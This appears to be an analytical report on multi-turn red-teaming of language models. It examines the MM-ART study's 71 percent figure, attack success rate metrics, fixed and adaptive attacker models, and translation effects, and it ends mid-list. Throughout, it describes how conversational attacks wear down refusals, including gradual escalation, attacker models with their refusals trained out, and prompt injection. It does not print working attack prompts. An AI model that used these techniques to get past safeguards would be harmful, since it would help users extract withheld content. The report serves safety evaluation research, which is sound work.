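# Multi-turn red-teaming of language models: how iterative conversational attacks exceed single-prompt evaluation

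## What a multi-turn red-team test is

A red-team test of a language model is an attempt to make the model produce output that its developer wants it to withhold. The tester plays a hostile or careless user, sends messages and records which replies are harmful. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) define red-teaming as a practice in which people or programs probe a model for harmful outputs and the developer then updates the model to avoid them. The probing also measures the share of attempts that succeed, which is used in safety reports and purchasing decisions. This success rate depends a good deal on whether the tester may hold a conversation rather than send a single prompt. In *Multi-lingual Multi-turn Automated Red Teaming for LLMs*, Singhania, Dupuy and colleagues (2025) found that it rose by 71 percent, in relative terms, over five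 turns in English.

After its first training, on large amounts of text, a language model will continue almost any text, harmful or not. Developers therefore train it further. They show it harmful requests paired with good refusals, or they have people compare two replies and then adjust the model towards the preferred one. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, call the result a refusal mechanism, by which the model identifies a request as harmful and declines to carry it out. A model that refused everything would be safe but useless, so Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) tracks both the rate of harmful replies and the rate at which the model refuses harmless requests. It also describes extra training on requests close to the line between harmful and harmless.

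This training makes a model tend to refuse, but nothing in the software enforces refusal. The tendency can fail when a request arrives in an unfamiliar form. A jailbreak is a message, or a series of messages, that causes such a failure. Many products add a system-level safeguard, which is a filter or monitor separate from the model. Meta's filter, Llama Guard 3, cut violations by 65 percent on average across the company's benchmarks but also increased refusals of harmless requests. A red-team test can give quite different results with and without the filter.

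### One prompt and a conversation

Suppose a restaurant runs a chat assistant that the developer has trained never to reveal the recipe for the house sauce. In a single-turn test, the tester sends one prompt asking for the recipe, with no earlier conversation. The assistant declines. The judge, the person or model that decides whether a reply is unsafe, records a failed attempt, and the tester moves to the next prompt on the list.

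In a multi-turn test, the tester sends several messages in one conversation. The tester might first ask what style of cooking the sauce belongs to, and the assistant answers, as it should. The tester next asks which flavours a diner would notice. In the third message, the tester takes a word from the second answer, such as "smoky", and asks what usually gives a sauce that taste. By the fifth turn, the assistant may have named most of the ingredients without receiving the direct request that it refused in the single-turn test. It may instead have refused from the third turn onward.

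In this report, a turn is one message to the model and the model's reply. The target model is the model being tested, and the conversation starter is the first message it receives. In some tests, a second language model, the attacker model, writes the tester's messages.

The fifth message differs from a fresh request because of the text in front of it. In an ordinary chat, the software sends the target the earlier conversation again with each new message. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, a framework for comparing multi-turn attacks, write this as

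$$r_t = M(q_t \mid H_{t-1})$$

where $M$ is the target model, $q_t$ is the tester's message at turn $t$, $r_t$ is the reply, and $H_{t-1}$ is the conversation so far, every earlier message with its reply. Once the target has answered, the new pair joins the history, so that $H_t = H_{t-1} \cup \{(q_t, r_t)\}$. Before the first turn the history is empty. A single-turn test is then just the case in which the tester stops after $r_1$.

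Next the judge scores the result. It may read the latest reply alone or the whole conversation, and in the sauce example this choice could settle the outcome: the fifth reply might contain a single ingredient, while the five replies together contain the recipe. With the score in hand, the tester has four options:

- continue, by sending a new message $q_{t+1}$ with the longer history $H_t$ behind it;
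- retry, by rewording $q_t$ and sending it at the same point in the conversation;
- restart, by going back to the first turn or to some other earlier one;
- stop, because the attempt has succeeded or the allowance has run out.

An attack is adaptive if its next message depends on the target's previous reply. A multi-turn test is non-adaptive if the tester writes all five messages beforehand and sends them regardless of how the assistant replies.

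Resampling means trying the same request again in a fresh conversation, where the target has no record of earlier attempts. Models usually generate replies with some randomness, so a request that is refused once may succeed on the fourth try. Five resampled attempts therefore give the tester five chances to succeed without building on earlier turns. A higher number of successes after five turns is not, on its own, evidence that the conversation caused them.

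### Attack success rate and what can change it

Most studies report their results as an attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts that the judge marks as successful. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, found it in 66 of the 76 red-teaming papers they reviewed. For single prompts the definition is simple. In Mazeika and colleagues' version,

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c\big(f_T(x_i),\, y\big)$$

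Here $x_i$ is one of $N$ finished test prompts, and $y$ is the harmful behaviour the tester wants to see. The target's reply, $f_T(x_i)$, is cut off after $T$ tokens (words or pieces of words). The classifier $c$ returns 1 if the reply shows the harmful behaviour and 0 otherwise. If 30 of 200 prompts succeed, the ASR is 15 percent.

A multi-turn test has to define what counts as an attempt. Singhania and colleagues count conversations and report the share with at least one unsafe reply at or before a given turn, called the cumulative ASR below. *MT-JailBench* counts harmful behaviours instead. This counting rule is one of six parts of a test that can change the reported number even when the target model stays the same.

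The conversation starter sets the topic and tone. An opening that demands the sauce recipe leads to a different conversation than one about regional cooking. The set of starters also determines which kinds of harm the test covers. A person, a prepared script or an attacker model may write the messages that follow, and this choice strongly affects the conversation. Skill varies even among people. Ganguli and colleagues found that only some of their testers were particularly effective.

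The target's context is the part of the conversation that the target receives. A test that gives the target the full history differs from one that shortens the history or deletes the turns in which the target refused. Tests also differ in their judge, and Wan and colleagues got different success rates when they ran eight automated judges on identical outputs.

The last part is the budget, which is how many turns, retries, restarts and strategies the tester may use on one request. A tester limited to one five-turn conversation is running a different test from one who may abandon ten conversations and report the eleventh. When Zhang, Wei and colleagues held budgets fixed, some attacks lost much of their advantage, and they concluded that ASR partly measures how much searching the attacker was allowed to do. A multi-turn ASR of 40 percent is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the budget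 and the other five parts.

### How one prompt became the standard

Early red-team datasets for chat models consisted of conversations. Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic recruited 324 crowdworkers in the United States and collected 38,961 attacks on models of up to 52 billion parameters. The workers held open-ended conversations in which they tried to make an assistant behave badly. The researchers asked for four turns but did not enforce this, and most conversations had one to four. After each message, the worker saw two candidate replies and picked the more harmful one. At the end, the workers rated their own success from 0 to 4, and by those ratings about 35 percent of attacks succeeded. That figure is hard to compare with later ones because the attackers judged their own success and had two chances per turn to get a harmful reply.

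In earlier work, Ganguli's group had found that showing the model example dialogues, to steer it towards helpful, honest and harmless answers, reduced toxic output on a fixed list of prompts. The example dialogues made no discernible difference when crowdworkers attacked the model. Ganguli and colleagues suggest that fixed prompts may be less adversarial than attacks through dialogue, but the two tests also differed in who wrote the messages and in what counted as harm.

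Conversations with people are expensive, though. Most of the workers received between $7.50 and $9.50 for five conversations, which comes to roughly $60,000 to $75,000 for the whole collection, not counting the cost of reviewing transcripts. The transcripts are also hard to reuse, because a worker's third message responds to what one model wrote at the second turn and may make no sense as a reply to another model. Each new target therefore needs new conversations, while a list of single prompts can be reused on every new model for only the cost of running it.

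Single-prompt tests were also attractive because they are easier to repeat. Mazeika and colleagues found at least nine different evaluation set-ups in earlier work on automated red-teaming, with so little overlap that nobody could rank the methods. Where a test looked for certain phrases in the output, changing the number of tokens that the target generated could move the attack success rate (ASR) by up to 30 percent. Their benchmark, HarmBench, fixes as much of the set-up as possible. It has 510 harmful behaviours and a set reply length of 512 tokens, and its targets always choose the most probable next token, so the same prompt should give the same reply. The researchers used it to compare 18 attack methods across 33 models and defences. Adaptive conversation would have made the tests less consistent, because two targets that answer the first message differently receive different tests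 from the second message on.

A single-turn score can still hide a long search. Some automated methods use the target's replies to rewrite a prompt many times before settling on the version that is scored. That final prompt still arrives with no conversation before it, and Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Holistic Automated Red Teaming for Large Language Models*, point out that this is quite unlike how people use a chatbot. Users whose first question fails tend to ask again in the same conversation. As a compromise, the paper's method gives every target the same opening questions, which preserves some comparability, and uses an attacker model to adapt the follow-ups to each target.

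Meta's red team reported the same concern from practice in 2024. The team, which included specialists in cybersecurity and adversarial machine learning, tried known and unpublished techniques in single-turn and multi-turn form, some of them with an automated attacker. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* summarises their finding: "Largely, multi-turn conversations lead to more harmful outputs." It adds that recovery can be difficult once a model has begun to produce violating content. The paper gives no rate for the finding and doesn't say how many turns or attempts it was based on, so the finding reflects experienced testers' judgement of the effect's direction but doesn't show its size.

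Single-prompt testing still remained the standard. AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry nonprofit MLCommons, grades chatbots from Poor to Excellent across 12 categories of hazard, using tests that each consist of one prompt and one reply. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025) argue in *AILuminate* that this format assesses immediate safety concerns precisely, but they acknowledge that it leaves out hazards that emerge over a long dialogue, risks that depend on context, and the cumulative effect of repeated use. They reserve multi-turn testing for future versions. MLCommons has since drafted a jailbreak benchmark that compares a system's ordinary score with its score under adversarial prompts. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that safety dropped for every model tested with such prompts on AILuminate, including several that had earned good grades under standard use.

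In *Proprietary Problems*, a report from the network company Cisco, Conley and Chang (2026) argue that HarmBench, AILuminate and similar benchmarks have a "single-turn bias" that systematically understates the risk from persistent attackers. Their data support a weaker claim, that single-prompt tests can either understate or overstate this risk. Their 15 models ranked differently on the two kinds of test, but three Amazon models failed less often in conversation than on single prompts.

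Newer public trackers test models with more than plain requests. Artificial Analysis's *Toward a safer future* (2026) index, launched in December, adds a test of refusals under common adversarial techniques to four existing evaluations. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* runs single-turn and multi-turn jailbreaks against 54 models, in separate benchmarks for chemical and biological weapons. The headline figure for each benchmark is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, combining both kinds of attack, so readers cannot tell from that figure alone how much the multi-turn conversation added.

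## The experiment behind the 71 percent figure

Singhania and colleagues, four researchers at Amazon, released their paper in April 2025 and published it the following month at a workshop on trustworthy language processing. They argue that human red-teaming is too expensive to repeat for every model in every language. Earlier automated methods had mostly covered either several conversation turns or several languages. Their method, Multi-lingual Multi-turn Automated Red Teaming (MM-ART), covers both with small, openly available attacker models.

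### How the test ran

The test uses 1,485 conversation starters in four sets. People wrote 117 of them, from instructions that contained no ready-made jailbreak templates. Another 178 come from Multi-Jail, a public benchmark built mostly from the crowdworker attacks that Anthropic collected in 2022. Language models wrote the rest, with 700 from Mistral-7B and 490 from the larger Mixtral-8x7B. For each batch, Singhania and colleagues showed the model five of the human starters from one category of harm and asked for new ones like them. They picked these two models because more strictly trained ones refuse to write attack prompts. Mistral-7B received two sentences of instructions, while Mixtral received longer instructions and a role to play, so a difference between the two machine-written sets could come from the model or from the instructions.

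The starters fall into seven categories: animal abuse, dangerous devices and substances, self-injury, misinformation, sexual content, discrimination and privacy. The machine-written sets have equal numbers in each category, but 47 of the 117 starters in the human set are about misinformation and only six are about privacy.

After the target's first reply, Mixtral-8x7B acts as the attacker model. It uses short instructions, the category of harm and the conversation so far to write a next message that stays on topic. The attack adapts to the target's replies, but each starter gets only one five-turn conversation, and the attacker never goes back to reword a message that the target refused. Earlier automated methods often allowed several rewrites per turn and used large commercial models with long instructions.

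The six targets all date from 2024. Four are Llama models from Meta, with 1, 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters; the others are Mistral Large 2 and Cohere's Command R+. Each target held conversations in English, Spanish, French, German, Arabic, Hindi and Japanese. Since the attacker model wrote better attacks in English, every other language needed machine translation in both directions. In Japanese, a conversation ran like this:

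1. Amazon Translate, the company's translation service, turns the English starter into Japanese, and the target answers in Japanese.
2. The same service translates the answer into English, and the software adds it to an English copy of the conversation.
3. Mixtral reads the English copy and writes the next message in English.
4. The service translates that message into Japanese, and the target receives it with the whole Japanese conversation in front of it.

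The judge, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also works in English and labels the latest reply safe or unsafe. If every starter ran against every target in every language, the experiment produced 62,370 conversations and about 312,000 replies, too many for a team of people to read.

The reported number is the cumulative ASR. Let $u_{i,s}$ be 1 if the judge marks the reply at turn $s$ of conversation $i$ as unsafe, and 0 if not. Over $N$ conversations, the cumulative ASR at turn $t$ is then

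$$A_t = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max\big(u_{i,1}, \dots, u_{i,t}\big)$$

A conversation that fails at turn two also counts as a failure at turns three, four and five, whatever the target writes afterwards. $A_1$ is the result of a single-turn test with the same starters, so one experiment provides both the single-turn and multi-turn results being compared.

### Fifteen points or 71 percent

In English, the cumulative ASR was 21 percent at turn one and 36 percent at turn five. There are two ways to express that rise:

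$$A_5 - A_1 = 36 - 21 = 15 \text{ points} \qquad\qquad \frac{A_5 - A_1}{A_1} = \frac{15}{21} \approx 71\%$$

Of 100 conversations, then, 21 fail on the first reply, another 15 fail in the next four turns, and 64 never fail. The paper's abstract gives only the relative increase, describing the models as "71% more vulnerable" after five turns. A reader who sees only that phrase could easily think that 71 in 100 conversations fail, or that the rate rose by 71 percentage points.

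The 21 and 36 percent figures are averages over four target models. Singhania and colleagues left the two smallest Llama models out of their detailed analysis because they did so badly on safety. With all six targets included, the English rate rises from 23.6 to 40.9 percent, an increase of 17 points, or 73 percent in relative terms, so the exclusion makes little difference to the English result.

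The paper's other headline figure, 195 percent, compares Japanese conversations at turn five with English ones at turn one. The rate was 62 percent for the Japanese conversations and 21 percent for the English ones, a relative increase of 195 percent. This comparison changes both the language and the length of the conversation. Within Japanese, the rate rose from 34 to 62 percent, a relative increase of 82 percent. Rounding also inflates the 195 percent figure slightly. The less rounded rates in the appendix, 61.9 and 21.4 percent, give an increase of about 190 percent.

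In Singhania and colleagues' results, switching to Japanese at turn one raised the ASR by 13 points, and five turns in English raised it by 15. Combining translation and conversation raised it by 41 points, so conversation raised the ASR more in Japanese than in English. The paper describes the combined effect as the sum of the two separate gains, but that sum is only 28 points.

### The starting rate and the relative rise

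The appendix breaks the English result down by starter set. These are the rates for all six targets:

| Starter set | Starters | Turn one | Turn five | Rise in points | Relative rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 117 | 25.9% | 44.7% | 18.8 | 73% |
| Multi-Jail | 178 | 17.9% | 33.0% | 15.1 | 84% |
| Written by Mistral-7B | 700 | 17.1% | 36.3% | 19.2 | 112% |
| Written by Mixtral-8x7B | 490 | 33.4% | 49.6% | 16.2 | 49% |

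Four more turns added between 15 and 19 points in every set. The relative rise ranges from 49 to 112 percent, mainly because the sets start from different rates. Mixtral's starters were the most effective at both turn one and turn five, but they have the smallest relative rise because 16 points is a smaller fraction of 33 than of 17. A tester could therefore raise the headline percentage just by choosing weaker starters.

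This makes 71 percent a poor figure to apply to other tests. The absolute rise varies less here, though the difference between a rise of 15 points and one of 19 probably means little too. With 117 starters, one target's rate on the human set has a margin of error of about nine points each way, and the paper reports no margins. The sets differ in topic as well as authorship, because many of the human starters concern misinformation.

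The average gives all four sets equal weight, so each human starter counts about six times as much as one from Mistral-7B. In English, weighting every starter equally barely changes the result, giving a rise from about 23 to 41 percent.

Refusal rate only partly measures the quality of an opening. On the first turn, targets refused 12 percent of the human starters, 49 percent of the Multi-Jail prompts and about 27 percent of each of the two machine-written sets. Yet Mixtral's set drew twice as many unsafe first replies in English as Mistral-7B's. A target that doesn't refuse may still give a harmless answer, and this seems to have happened more often with Mistral-7B's simpler prompts.

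Multi-Jail had the lowest success rate overall. Singhania and colleagues suggest this is because its prompts are direct questions, which recent models recognise, and because they have been public long enough for developers to train against them. An early refusal also stays in the conversation and makes later success much less likely. Even so, follow-up turns raised the success rate in English by 15 points here too, so the increase doesn't depend on unusually good opening prompts.

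### The curve over five turns

Most of the rise came early. The cumulative ASR grew by 30 to 40 percent in relative terms between turns one and two, depending on the language, but by only 5 to 7 percent between turns four and five. English had the slowest growth, so its figures should be at the bottom of both ranges. If so, the second turn added about 6 of the 15 points, the third and fourth together about 7, and the fifth about 2.

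A cumulative curve tends to flatten because a conversation that has already failed can't be counted again. The failure rate among conversations that have not yet failed avoids this problem. That rate was 21 percent at turn one (21 of 100), 8 percent at turn two (about 6 of 79), and about 3 percent by turn five (roughly 2 of 65). The chance of a first failure was therefore by far the highest at the first message, and it fell as the conversation went on.

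That doesn't necessarily mean the targets became more careful in later turns. The easiest topics drop out first, which leaves a harder mix for the later turns, including many conversations that opened with a refusal. Mixtral may also have run short of new angles on the same subject. Singhania and colleagues note that the curve had not levelled off at turn five, and they expect more failures in longer conversations. But this metric keeps rising as long as even a few conversations fail for the first time at each turn.

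It also cannot fall, because by the definition above $A_{t+1}$ is never smaller than $A_t$. A target that gave one unsafe reply at turn two and then refused three times has the same score at turn five as one that stayed unsafe throughout. A medical benchmark gives an idea of how much this can hide. Jamil and Schmitt (2026), in *TAF-MED*, tested eight models on 500 scenarios of three turns each. In every scenario, a user with a serious illness announces a plan to treat it without a doctor, asks for medication advice and then asks again in two other ways. Every model gets the same messages, whatever it replies.

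Jamil and Schmitt report an unsafe rate of 26.4 percent at the first turn, 63.0 percent at the second and 53.1 percent at the third. Of the 2,521 conversations with an unsafe second reply, 495 returned to a fully safe reply at the third turn. Their counts also give the cumulative share of conversations with at least one unsafe reply, which rises from 26 percent at the first turn to about 66 percent at the second and 71.6 percent at the third.

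The cumulative rate is the right one to report if the harm lies in a piece of information, because a later refusal doesn't take the information back. A developer who wants to know whether the model recovers needs the rate at each turn. Singhania and colleagues published only the cumulative rate, so their results don't show how often a target returned to refusing after giving an unsafe reply.

### Seven languages

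With all six targets included, the rates by language were these:

| Language | Turn one | Turn five | Rise in points | Relative rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 23.6% | 40.9% | 17.3 | 73% |
| Spanish | 22.8% | 44.7% | 21.9 | 96% |
| French | 24.4% | 48.5% | 24.1 | 99% |
| German | 27.7% | 53.0% | 25.3 | 91% |
| Arabic | 34.3% | 59.0% | 24.7 | 72% |
| Hindi | 38.3% | 65.8% | 27.5 | 72% |
| Japanese | 42.2% | 71.1% | 28.9 | 68% |

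Japanese has the largest rise in percentage points but the smallest relative rise. A rate that starts above 40 percent has less room to double, and the smallest Llama model's rate in Japanese could not double because it started at 59 percent. It ended at 94 percent. The rise in percentage points also varies across languages, though it was nearly constant across starter sets. The safest way to report such a result is to give both the starting and final rates.

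The four languages written in the Latin alphabet started close together and separated after the second turn. Among the four larger targets, German ended 7 points above English. Singhania and colleagues take this as support for the hypothesis that developers teach refusal mostly with short conversations in English. If so, a model would behave about equally well in both languages at first and less well in German as the conversation grew, which fits the pattern. But they examined no training data, and two rounds of machine translation per turn also make a German conversation increasingly different from an English one.

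The researchers tested the translation only at turn one, by comparing Multi-Jail's human translations with machine translations of the same prompts. The difference in ASR was insignificant for Italian, Arabic and Thai, and under five points for Bengali. Of these languages, only Arabic appears in the main experiment. The comparison also provides little evidence about turn five, by which time the software has translated five messages in one direction and at least four replies in the other. Because the judge reads the replies in English, a bad translation of a reply could raise or lower the ASR.

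Evidence from languages with less training data suggests that poor translation usually weakens an attack. In *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages*, Marx and Dunaiski (2026) used Google Translate to translate 55 multi-turn conversations that human testers had already used successfully in English, then sent them to seven commercial models. Success rates in Afrikaans were close to those in English. They were lower in isiXhosa and isiZulu, but the models also produced more irrelevant or nonsensical text in those languages, which suggests they had failed to understand the messages.

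When native speakers replaced the automated test, average success across all the languages rose from 60 to 76 percent. Marx and Dunaiski conclude that translation quality is the critical factor, but their English result makes that hard to accept in full. English conversations needed no translation, yet their success rate rose from 73 to 88 percent, a slightly larger rise than for isiXhosa and isiZulu. The native speakers could adapt each message to the model's last reply, whereas the automated test sent fixed messages, and adaptation alone could account for gains of that size.

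So translation errors probably didn't cause MM-ART's high rates in Hindi and Japanese by garbling the attack, since garbled messages would more likely have lowered the rates. Neither study establishes how the errors affected the judge.

Translation alone may also be becoming less effective. Marx and Dunaiski tested 47 translated Multi-Jail prompts in single turns, and only one model, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, gave harmful replies more than 10 percent of the time in any language. In the Amazon experiment, Multi-Jail prompts had drawn unsafe first replies 26 percent of the time in Arabic and 40 percent in Japanese. The two studies used different languages, targets and judges, so the gap doesn't measure improvement. The gap is still a reason to treat the 195 percent figure with caution, because a good part of that increase was already present at turn one.

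### Six targets

The average also covers quite different models. In English, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters had the lowest rate at both the start and the end, rising from 13 to 27 percent. Command R+ rose from 24 to 38 percent, and the smallest Llama model from 31 to 59 percent. In relative terms, the 8-billion-parameter model looks the most vulnerable to conversation even though it was the safest of the six, because its rate rose by 108 percent, compared with 54 percent for Command R+. In percentage points, the two increases were almost equal, at 14 and 13.

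The 8-billion model had the lowest turn-five rate of the six in every language except Japanese, where its rate was 65 percent, higher than any target's rate in English. Meta doesn't officially support Japanese or Arabic in these models, but they can converse in both. Singhania and colleagues conclude that testing only the supported languages understates the risk. However, official support doesn't reliably predict safety, since all four Llama models did better in Arabic than in Hindi, which Meta does support. English wasn't always the safest language either. The largest Llama model had its lowest turn-five rate in French, and Mistral Large 2 in Spanish.

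A medium-sized Llama model was safer than both the smaller and the larger ones. According to the paper, small models can learn only so many skills, so their safety suffers, while large models know so many ways to be harmful that training can't cover them all. That may be right, but it rests on four models, and the two smallest differ from the others in more than size because they belong to a later release, Llama 3.2.

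Attacks succeeded at similar rates across the targets on animal abuse, misinformation and discrimination, but the less strictly trained models did clearly worse on privacy, self-injury, dangerous devices and sexual content. Privacy prompts often ask about a particular person, and most targets reply that they have no such information. Command R+ failed in more than half of its privacy conversations. It also refused fewer opening messages than any other target.

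The paper gives an average of 68.5 percent at turn five for languages not written in the Latin alphabet, but that average covers only Hindi and Japanese. Including Arabic lowers it to 65.3 percent. For Mistral Large 2 and Command R+, the appendix lists the same rates at turn one as at turn five in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese. The turn-one rates look like a copying error, because the averages printed beside them imply much lower values, so there is no usable figure for how much the conversation added for those two models in those three languages. These problems don't affect the English results, including the 71 percent figure.

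### Limits of the comparison

Testing with five turns found more failures than testing with one, in every language and with every set of starters. Singhania and colleagues ran no control in which the target received the same request five times, each in a new conversation, so the experiment can't show how much of the increase came from the conversation itself.

The baseline is also gentler than "single-turn" might suggest, because a tester with only one message would write it differently. Singhania and colleagues note that single-turn prompts have to be direct and aggressive because they get one chance, whereas their method probes a topic gradually. The first turn of an MM-ART conversation starts that process, and nobody had optimised it to succeed by itself. The Multi-Jail prompts were designed for single-turn use, but they are plain questions without any jailbreak technique, and they did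 no better at turn one than most of the other starters. The 71 percent figure therefore compares five turns with an ordinary first message. The gain might be much smaller if the baseline were the strongest single prompt an attacker could find.

Other features of the design probably reduced the number of failures found. All the follow-up messages came from one attacker model, Mixtral-8x7B, which was already modest by 2025 standards. It worked from simple instructions and could not retry after a refusal. The paper reports no systematic check of whether the attacker's messages stayed relevant to the conversation or to the category of harm. A more capable attacker, or the same one allowed to retry, would probably have found more failures. The 15 points are best understood as the gain from giving a modest automated attacker four extra messages.

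The absolute rates also depend on the judge, and a second judge gave far lower rates for the same conversations. The target models are also old. Developers have released several generations of models since 2024 and have had time to train against such attacks, so neither the 21 nor the 36 percent figure should be taken as an estimate for a current model.

### The figure in later reports

Other publications tend to cite the result without its conditions. In their May 2026 Cisco report, Conley and Chang write that Singhania and colleagues demonstrated "71% increased vulnerability after five-turn conversations" compared with single-turn evaluation. They use it to support their own results on 15 commercial models. They don't mention that the increase is relative, that it applies to English or that it comes from four models released in 2024. The Cisco blog post about the report attributes the number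 to "recent multi-turn red-teaming research", with a link but no names. Both follow the wording of the original abstract, although the abstract does mention English.

*A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen, 2026) omits the 71 percent figure and reports that MM-ART found vulnerability that "increases sharply with conversation length". Vulnerability did rise sharply at the second turn, but by the fifth turn the increase had slowed to about two points in English conversations.

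The 71 percent figure can't be used to convert a model's single-prompt failure rate into a multi-turn one. In a Cisco test by Conley and Chang, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 failed on 2.74 percent of single prompts. A 71 percent increase would put it at 4.7 percent in conversation, but they measured 24.68 percent. The multi-turn rate can also differ between tests of the same model. Mistral Large 2 failed in 40 percent of English conversations with MM-ART, while an earlier Cisco study, with a different attacker and different prompts, reported 92.78 percent.

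## How the next message is chosen

After the conversation starter, red-team tests produce the tester's messages in four ways:

- A fixed script contains every message before the test begins, and every target receives the same ones.
- An adjustable plan also exists beforehand, but the tester rewords or adds a message when the target refuses.
- An adaptive writer, usually an attacker model, composes each message after reading the target's last reply.
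- A human tester can do any of these things and can also abandon an idea halfway through.

### Fixed scripts

A fixed script is easy to rerun, and it sends every target the same messages, so the tester can't cause differences in their scores. In *MultiBreak*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a collection of 10,389 scripted conversations of two to six turns, covering 2,665 distinct harmful aims. They trained three attacker models to write whole conversations, tested these on five other models and kept the ones that succeeded often enough. Another model rewrote those that nearly succeeded, and the attacker models then trained on the successes.

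Because the collection includes only conversations that had already worked on some model, a high success rate on a new target shows that old attacks carry over to it. The rate doesn't estimate how often a newly written hostile conversation would succeed.

A script's later messages may also not fit what a new target has said, the same problem that made Anthropic's crowdworker transcripts hard to reuse. The target might then give a harmless answer only because the conversation doesn't make sense. *SAGE* (2025), a framework for testing the safety of particular applications, criticizes static multi-turn tests because they can produce incoherent conversations.

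One remedy is to write the assistant's side of the conversation as well. The system card that OpenAI released with GPT-5.1 in November 2025 describes long test conversations whose earlier turns contained bad replies from the company's past models. Such a conversation is coherent, but the target model has to continue from mistakes it might never have made.

OpenAI now uses simulated users to test models on mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, and each simulated user's messages depend on the target's replies. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), the company made the change because these conversations are more varied and closer to real use, and because models were nearing the top score on the older tests. The older tests use fixed dialogues and check whether the final reply breaks OpenAI's policy, while the new ones measure the share of all replies that comply.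 GPT-5.5 Instant's 91.3 percent on the new self-harm test is therefore not comparable with a score from a fixed dialogue.

### Three writers against one target

Sheoran and Hao (2026), in *MultiTurnPSB*, compared a script, a plan and an adaptive writer on the same target. They put 466 risky medical questions to OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini and followed each with three more messages. In the script, those messages applied pressure in a set order. In the second version, an attacker model kept that order but reworded each message after seeing the target's reply. In the third, the attacker model read the whole conversation and chose its own tactics. The same judge scored every reply, and these are the unsafe rates at each turn:

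| Writer | Turn one | Turn two | Turn three | Turn four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed script | 34.5% | 50.9% | 60.3% | 58.6% |
| Fixed order, reworded | 34.3% | 54.9% | 54.5% | 59.7% |
| Free choice | 34.8% | 77.7% | 77.5% | 78.8% |

At turn four, rewording added about one point to the script's rate, well within the margin of error for 466 conversations. Free choice of tactic added another 19 points. Sheoran and Hao conclude that choosing the right tactic matters far more than improving the wording of one chosen in advance.

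In this experiment, the free writer, which could adapt to each reply, found more failures than the script did, but tactical skill may not be the reason. In the paper's own analysis of the messages, most of the free writer's advantage was already there at turn two, yet 51 percent of its second messages restated the request without any particular strategy. The advantage may have a simpler cause, such as follow-ups that fit the previous reply. The free writer also worked from different instructions and a longer list of tactics.

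Targets are harder to compare when the attacker adapts its messages to their replies, because after the first turn they are no longer answering the same messages. Against Claude Sonnet 4.5, the free writer's success rate fell from 31.8 percent at turn one to 4.1 percent at turn four. The gap between the two models is too large to dismiss, but part of it could come from the attacker model writing weaker messages after firm refusals.

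Human testers are the most flexible at choosing the next message, but their attacks are the hardest to repeat. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, credit people with discovering strategies that automated methods had not found, including multi-turn attacks. People also miss some effective inputs, because certain strings that break a model are unlike anything a person would type. A recorded human conversation can be reused as a script. One public collection, MHJ, has 537 such conversations of two to 34 turns, and *AMT-X* (2026) reports that the human attacks behind it succeeded more than 70 percent of the time against defences that had performed well in automated single-turn tests. On a new target, though, these recordings have the same weakness as any other script.

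### The attacker model's ability

When a model writes the messages, its own training affects the score. Sheoran and Hao also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 attack another copy of itself. At turn two, 49.4 percent of the target's replies were unsafe, compared with 28.3 percent when the weaker GPT-4o-mini wrote the messages. Later turns were not comparable because the attacking Claude increasingly refused to write attacks. It refused 8 percent of the time at turn two, 32 percent at turn three and 54 percent at turn four. The software didn't detect these refusals and sent them to the target as if a user had written them. Without a check for this, a test can make the target look safer than it is because the attacker has stopped attacking.

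Singhania and colleagues avoided refusals by picking a less strictly trained attacker model. Panfilov and colleagues instead removed the refusals from 22 open models by briefly training them on about 1,500 harmful examples. They then tested more than 600 attacker-target pairings on 50 harmful requests, using Crescendo, a multi-turn attack that escalates gradually, and three methods that rewrite a single prompt.

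An attacker's average success rose almost linearly with its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Success against a given target fell steeply once the target was more capable than the attacker. Four early Llama models resisted attacks better than this pattern predicts, which suggests that heavy safety training can partly make up for lower ability. The analysis used the best result from any of the four methods for each attacker-target pair, so it doesn't give a separate curve for conversational attacks.

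If the pattern holds for multi-turn attacks, success rates on a test that keeps the same attacker model for years will fall as targets become more capable, even if the targets' safety training stays the same. Attacker models tend to stay in use for a long time. For example, *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (September 2026) ran three attack frameworks with their default attacker, GPT-4o, a model from 2024, to stay consistent with earlier work.

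Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, used a copy of each target model to write the attacker's messages, so that the two sides were equally matched. A safety classifier labeled both sides of the conversation to check whether the attacker was becoming more aggressive. Over 51 turns, the share of safe replies fell from 85–100 percent to 15–44 percent, depending on the model and prompt. The attacker's messages generally became less openly harmful, so increasing aggression doesn't seem to explain the decline. However, a mild message can still pursue a harmful aim, and the study used only two opening prompts.

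Developers can also train a model to carry out the attacks. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an OpenAI model that learned by attacking a group of targets while they were trained to resist it. The model specialises in prompt injection, in which the attack is placed in something an AI agent reads, such as a search result. When tested on scenarios from a public competition, it succeeded in more of them than human red-teamers had.

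Wallace and colleagues also tested an ordinary, untrained attacker model and found that, for the same number of queries to the target, it succeeded more often when it could read each result before trying again than when its tries were independent. The attacker was revising one message at a fixed place in a prepared conversation, so the target never saw the earlier tries. Adaptation can therefore help an attacker even without a growing dialogue.

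### Five parts of an attack

Published attacks combine a writer with rules for retrying, restarting and scoring, which makes it hard to tell what the writer contributes. *MT-JailBench* divides an attack into five modules that researchers can exchange:

- the judge $E$ scores each reply;
- the strategy $\pi$ sets the general direction of the conversation;
- prompt generation $G$ writes the next message;
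- refinement $U$ rewrites a message that failed;
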